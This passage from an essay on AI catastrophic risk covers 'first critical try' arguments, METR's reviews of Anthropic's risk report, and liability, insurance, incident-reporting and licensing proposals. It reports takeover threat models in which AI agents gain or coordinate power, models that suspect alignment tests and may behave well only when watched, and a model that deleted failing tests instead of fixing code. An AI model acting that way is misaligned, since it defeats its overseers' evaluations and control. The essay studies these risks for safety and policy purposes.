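Having only one chance is not frightening in itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the example of a sip from a new bottle of water. A drinker killed by poisoned water could not learn from the mistake, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. People also landed on the moon on the first attempt, after practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to be useful. Carlsmith concludes that the worry about AI also depends on the claim that people won't be able to learn enough from similar situations with lower stakes.

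He ties the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until AI systems have this ability, people are safe because the systems can't take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the systems don't choose to. People may not notice when AI systems gain this ability, and each later, more powerful system could bring another critical try.

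Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI agents could have this ability:

| Type of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other agents | Keep everyone else strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents could take over if they worked together, and they are able to do so | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from coordinating |
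| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if many agents sought it at about the same time, even with no common plan | Harder still, because preventing communication isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Catch and contain each attempt before the next |

This analysis supports one of the optimists' better replies, that it may be possible to avoid some kinds of critical try altogether. If power stays widely spread, people would survive one agent's attempt to seize it and could study the failure. Carlsmith thinks we should try to ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over the world.

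Carlsmith is less hopeful about groups of agents. To restrain one very capable agent, people might need other capable agents, for instance to defend computer networks against it. Together, those agents might then be strong enough to take over. He thinks some group of agents will probably become able to do this eventually if AI development continues unabated. The agents would still have to choose to take over, and they might not all do so.

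Uncoordinated attempts are dangerous mainly if they come close together. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people have time to deal with the first. A war could shorten the gap by tempting many agents at once. Using one model everywhere could presumably do the same, because copies of a model are likely to make similar choices. An insurer whose clients all depend on the same model also risks many failures at once. In both cases, using different models makes failures more likely to happen one at a time.

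### Yudkowsky's irretrievable failures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that humanity will get only one real attempt at controlling AI far more capable than people. In 2026 he defended the argument with examples from engineering and war, and suggested calling it the problem of irretrievability.

Nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so its engineers made sure it could receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers similarly expect to correct an AI system after release by updating it or switching it off, but a fault could prevent them from doing either.

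NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked into the pipes during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, a thorough knowledge of the physics and years to prepare. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft, and that they face a larger step from a safe test to a dangerous system.

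Critics often accuse Yudkowsky of saying that people can learn nothing about alignment before the first critical try. Christiano agrees that developers must succeed on that try, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments beforehand, and complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the need to succeed the first time with an inability to learn beforehand. Yudkowsky denies that he ever meant people should work everything out from theory. He asks whether they will learn enough, and compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Repayment would be some evidence, but a clever thief would also repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

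The examples show that tests can miss a fatal fault, but they don't show how often this happens. Viking 1 had landed and worked for six years before it received the bad update. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940. France had no chance to rebuild them and try again. But Germany's attack was also a gamble that it could not easily repeat, and the attack succeeded. An AI system that tried to seize power might also have only one chance, although people who defeated it could still build another AI system.

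### Two dozen changes

Yudkowsky gave rough numbers for his pessimism in an exchange under *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), an essay from his institute that argues for an international halt to the development of AI far smarter than any human. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems nobody can fully trust, thought the essay paid too little attention to the possibility of a gradual transition. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before much stronger ones, researchers could study when these earlier AIs turn against their makers and test ways to prevent it. Shlegeris still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%.

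Yudkowsky replied with an analogy about a city that raises a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, the city has to use its experience with a dragon that couldn't burn it down to judge one that can. Having a hundred dragons with different owners would not solve the problem, because the city would still have learned only from groups of dragons too weak to destroy it.

He then supposed, in the comments on *The Problem*, that two dozen things change between the period when people can observe failures safely and the period when a failure kills them. For example, AI systems might become smarter than any human, or models might start writing their successors. In this scenario, developers notice 12 of the changes because early versions appear naturally. They imagine another 6 and deliberately create them to study them. Nobody foresees the remaining 6. Two-thirds of the developers' tested solutions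 survive those 6 changes, but one-third fail and everybody dies.

Yudkowsky doesn't give the number of solutions. If there is one for each of the 18 changes the developers prepared for, 6 will fail on average. If the solutions fail independently and all are necessary, the chance that all 18 work is (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.07%. For a 90% chance of success, each would have to be about 99.4% reliable.

These numbers are invented, so the result is not evidence of doom. They are useful because they show which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

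The model assumes that all six unforeseen changes arrive before anyone can react. Shlegeris saw no reason to expect two dozen changes at once, since machine learning doesn't normally jump that much, though he didn't expect only one thing to go wrong at a time either. Suppose each unforeseen change does equal damage, and developers can safely observe and repair the effects of five of them. If only one change cannot be handled this way, the chance that every solution works rises from 0.07% to about 30%. A gradual transition therefore helps a great deal in this model, but one unforeseen change would still make failure more likely than success.

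The sketch also assumes that every solution must work. Developers could instead build several for each problem, so that one can fail harmlessly. With three independent solutions for each of the 18 problems, the chance that every problem has at least one working solution is about 51%, even after all six unforeseen changes. With five solutions per problem, it is about 93%. But spare solutions, like extra safeguards, add little if they all fail together.

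Shlegeris's more basic objection was that two situations can differ in many ways and still be alike in the ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought the step to a dangerous system was frightening mainly because an AI working against people would hide this until it could win. If people could be confident that the AI was not doing this, he saw much less reason for their safety methods to fail just as it became able to take over. He also thought that methods that had kept working while developers slowly enlarged their models would probably work for one more tenfold increase in effective computing power.

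Yudkowsky answered that the methods were already failing, since a model then in use deleted tests that its code couldn't pass instead of fixing the code. This is fair evidence that developers sell models with known faults, but Shlegeris was talking about what would happen if developers fixed such faults before continuing. They disagreed partly about whether AI companies would be that patient.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that nobody can test a theory if the decisive evidence for it arrives only when everyone dies. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Untestability is a real weakness, but the optimistic prediction that lessons will carry over shares it, because nobody can confirm that prediction before the critical try. Both sides can still make predictions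 about smaller steps, such as whether a method that works on this year's models will work on next year's.

### Safe because they can't, or safe because they won't?

Developers already rely on lessons from earlier models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that their makers did not intend. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with earlier models could be misleading.

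The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

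In Carlsmith's terms, METR thought people were safe chiefly because the models couldn't cause a catastrophe. If a model can't do something, the fact that it hasn't is very weak evidence that it wouldn't if it could. So the clean record up to July 2026 is much better evidence that those models were safe to use than it is for any claim about stronger ones.

The review is modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review doesn't show that later models are dangerous, since better safeguards or training could replace the protection that earlier models' weakness gave, but it does mean that somebody has to show that they have.

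It is also getting harder to confirm that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Evaluators who can't tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold may also struggle to notice when it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

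### Models that suspect a test

Researchers can imitate a critical try instead of waiting for one. They might let a model discover what looks like an unguarded way out of its sandbox and watch whether it leaves. If it does, they have found a dangerous tendency without any damage, and they can test remedies on a model that can't do much harm. This is probably the best way to make lessons carry over, but it works only if the model believes the opportunity is real.

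UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

Test awareness could greatly weaken the evidence from clean tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test 96% of the time, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Forty clean tests rule out only rates above about 7.5%.

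The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. Its suspicion was correct, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The figure also covers only one model before its release. To interpret it, we would need to know how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the model evidently couldn't tell tests from real use, and its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour in use. If the rate were 2%, a clean record in tests would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

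A model can also mistake reality for a test, as Claude did in some of the hacking exercises that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. In AISI's replays of its own July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

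Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A model that attacks what it believes is a simulated person may one day wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A model that behaves well may be well aligned, or may only have noticed that it was being tested.

Developers could rely more on watching models at work, but this is also becoming harder. Commonly, one AI model reads another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that make this possible, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

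Records of ordinary use at least avoid the worry that a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. But before a critical try, people most need to know how a model behaves when it could do something drastic and get away with it, and these records contain very few such moments.

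## What can replace market learning where one failure is too large?

Nobody can safely find out whether a model would cause a catastrophe by letting it try, so people have to limit the danger in advance. Lawmakers can threaten penalties for causing harm, impose rules that apply before any harm occurs, or do both.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better if firms know more than regulators about a risk, because firms can then pick the cheapest precautions. It works worse if firms can't pay for the harm or if victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth test is the cost of running each system, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everyone. The table applies the tests to one bounded and one unbounded use of AI.

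| Test | A shop's refund agent | A model that could help someone start an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The shop and its supplier, which favours liability | The developer, which favours liability, though nobody knows much |
| Can the firm pay? | Usually, which favours liability | No, which favours rules |
| Will victims sue? | Probably, since the shop has records and a contract | Probably not, since few could trace the outbreak to the model |
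| Which costs less to run? | Liability, since there are far too many agents to inspect | Rules, since only a few developers build such models |

For the refund agent, all four tests favour liability, unless its supplier could not pay the damages. The epidemic model is a harder case, because regulators know less about it than the developer does. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself, and that using both is generally better. For instance, a rule might require every developer to test for dangerous biological ability, while the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take any further cheap precautions they know of.

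### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could make developers buy insurance, as Texas did with oil drillers, so that an insurer also has a stake in preventing accidents.

Trout would require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban captives, through which companies insure themselves. If lawmakers instead made many companies carry about $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm, he thinks insurers would probably compete to sell it. But they would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and the largest developers would use captives.

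Nobody sells such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, with premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would fail for coverage much above $500 million. Governments would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or force insurers to share the risk. Trout prefers a mutual because its members would benefit from one another's safety research and could lend it engineers.

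Even $2 billion of cover would close only part of the gap between private and public incentives. The $10 billion firm with a 0.1% yearly risk of a $500 billion accident would pay up to $5 million a year for a programme that halves the risk. If it also had to buy $2 billion of cover at 6%, and the insurer cut the premium by a tenth for adopting the programme, the firm would save another $12 million a year. It would then pay up to $17 million a year for a programme worth $250 million a year to the public.

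The discount also assumes that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt. Trout replies that insurers can refuse cover to developers that skip specific precautions, and that even a crude premium based on the size of a business discourages reckless expansion. He also finds that insurers price risks fairly well once they have thought of them, but suffer ruinous losses from risks they haven't. Governments did no better at foreseeing the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long lockdowns of the Covid-19 pandemic.

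### Government backstops

After the 2001 attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Bank loans required that cover, so the exclusions grounded commercial flights and halted large building projects. Deaths and destroyed property account for about $56 billion of the estimated $150 billion in losses from the attacks, and the report attributes most of the total to fear and its effect on spending.

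Congress responded with a backstop, promising that the government would pay part of any very large terrorism loss, and insurers returned to the market. But the programme is a plain subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. For AI, they suggest layers of coverage like those in the Price-Anderson Act, under which the nuclear industry pays before taxpayers do. In return for its backing, the government could demand better security. It could also share the results of its classified tests with insurers.

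*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. The fee companies are charged for that backing therefore matters. Under Price-Anderson, the government set a plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power by a fixed rate, so an owner could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy for respondents who expect most others to be honest. A developer would still gain by understating the risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting its fee. Even honest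 experts can be wrong about the risk, and a fee based on a bad estimate would give developers the wrong incentive.

Trout points out that governments are judgment-proof too if the harm is extinction. The fee could still discourage a developer from taking such a risk, because the developer pays it before anything goes wrong.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would make developers pay for uninsurable risks through lawsuits over smaller harms. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people, some of whom fall ill and sue. The developer evidently lost control of the system, and the failure could have been much worse. Each patient would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages of

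S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. EP measures how closely the patient's injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halved injuries like this patient's would also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If those precautions would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of the same measure over all the compensable harms.

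Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, that catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, so N, the expected harm from it, is $10 million. If CT, the expected compensable harm, is $2 million, a patient who lost $200,000 accounts for a tenth of it. If that patient's injury has an average link to the catastrophe, the punitive damages are a tenth of N, or $1 million. If all the patients together lost $2 million, the developer would pay $2 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which together equal the full expected harm.

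A developer that halved the patients' injuries without making a catastrophe less likely would save $1 million in compensation but still owe $10 million in punitive damages. If it halved the chance of a catastrophe instead, it would save $5 million.

The method works only if somebody suffers a small harm first. If the system had only one chance in a thousand of injuring any patient, the developer would have to pay about $10 billion when it did, so that the average payment came to $10 million. Many firms couldn't pay that. Larger catastrophes raise the same problem. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which would cost a developer $80 billion if we value eight billion lives at $10 million each. At one in ten thousand, the cost would be $8 trillion.

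Trout's 2024 paper also objects that courts might find the damages unconstitutional, that small harms linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that juries' estimates of the link would vary wildly. It adds that a developer might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety research. Weil suggests that experts could estimate N from model evaluations, by multiplying the chance that a system could cause each kind of catastrophe by the chance that it would. But METR's reviews showed that evaluators already struggle to estimate both.

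In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that a developer might learn to prevent small harms without doing much about large ones. Weil would therefore give EP a lot of weight. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability handles uninsurable risks badly if they are unlikely to produce small harms that serve as warnings.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil's wider plan combines punitive damages, strict liability, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Congress may move partway toward this plan. The CLAIM Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would help outsiders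 take an AI developer to court, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### Reporting near misses

People can learn about a catastrophe from near misses if those involved report them. Pilots report theirs partly because the American aviation regulator usually waives the penalty when they do. Weil's punitive damages would discourage reporting, because a developer that might owe millions for a small harm has more reason to hide it. Lawmakers could waive those damages for developers that report promptly, but then a developer could avoid the charge for uninsurable risk by promptly reporting every harm.

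Trout and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of severe incidents and having the US standards agency NIST run a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest. They also point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and drew safety lessons from them. They credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths.

Existing laws cover much less. Mengesha and colleagues describe the duties that lawmakers had passed by May 2026, not all of which had taken effect:

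- The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, a category defined by what a system is for, report to national authorities. No one has a duty to combine the reports or publish them.
- California's SB 53 applies to a handful of leading developers. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and the reports need not be public.
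- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similar.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. The state laws also leave out many near misses. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally require actual harm, such as an injury, for an incident to be reportable, although they also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not have been reportable.

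SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, which killed 47 people and cost several hundred million dollars, would probably have fallen just short on size alone. These thresholds are far below the losses a country can survive, and closer to the point where a medium-sized company could no longer pay.

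The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. A triage fault that killed 2,200 people a year, one patient at a time across 300 hospitals, might never qualify. According to FPF, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act left out "single incident".

### Licences and limits on use

A regulator can also cap the damage in advance by deciding who may use a model, what it may connect to, or whether the developer may release it. This is the only substitute that still works when nobody could pay for the harm or learn from it, but it also relies most heavily on the regulator's judgment.

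The European Union has gone furthest. Kierans and colleagues explain that the AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the worst agent incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

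The United States has no comparable federal statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A licence before a developer can release an advanced model | Private organisations, not the government, would do the testing |
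| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent testing of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government testers inside companies, safety standards, liability for unintended harm to third parties, and limits on how fast abilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

Only the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, has a Republican backer. Its testers would check models before developers used them internally, which would cover cases that the European law may miss. The 18-month delay is serious. If the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would be about 14 times as long by the end of that period. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt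 a model almost immediately.

The threshold for blocking a model may matter as much as the power to block it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that used the same figures as SB 53. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. A threshold that works well in a reporting law, where deaths can be counted after an accident, can work badly here because a regulator deciding whether to block a model has to predict them. If the law requires strong proof that a model could kill more than 50 people, the regulator may not have that proof until the deaths have happened.

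### Do rules before harm also block learning?

Wildavsky's objection, that people can't learn from something they aren't allowed to try, applies to all of this. Too much caution can also protect a more harmful alternative. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites an estimate that pollution from American coal power plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. It puts the eventual deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster at about 4,000. Rules that kept coal plants running by making nuclear power too expensive may have caused many deaths.

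The article also explains why waiting for experience can fail. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that society knows too little to control a technology when it is new, and that by the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Car makers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them cut emissions. This worked out tolerably only because the damage built up slowly enough for the rules to catch up.

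Nuclear power and aviation escaped much of this dilemma, according to the article. Engineers built in several layers of protection, so most failures stayed small, and companies tracked those failures carefully. The rules that limited damage therefore still left many small failures to learn from. A licence for an AI model could work the same way if it allowed a few monitored users at first and more as evidence came in, as drug trials do.

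This reply is weaker for AI than for reactors. The article notes that operators learn most from stable, standardised systems, while AI developers replace their models every few months. A licensing office could easily spend a year learning about a model that is no longer in use by the end of it. The article also lists technologies with broad and poorly defined abilities among the hardest to regulate.

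Rules can also outlive the reasons for them. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its limits on genetic research as the evidence improved, but many agencies have little reason to relax theirs, since the public blames them for accidents and rarely for benefits that never arrived. Trout suggests giving his proposed government programme an expiry date, so that it lasts only as long as it is useful. If a licensing law also had an expiry date, Congress would have to look at the evidence before renewing it. But the law might lapse because Congress was busy, just as the models became dangerous enough to make it necessary.
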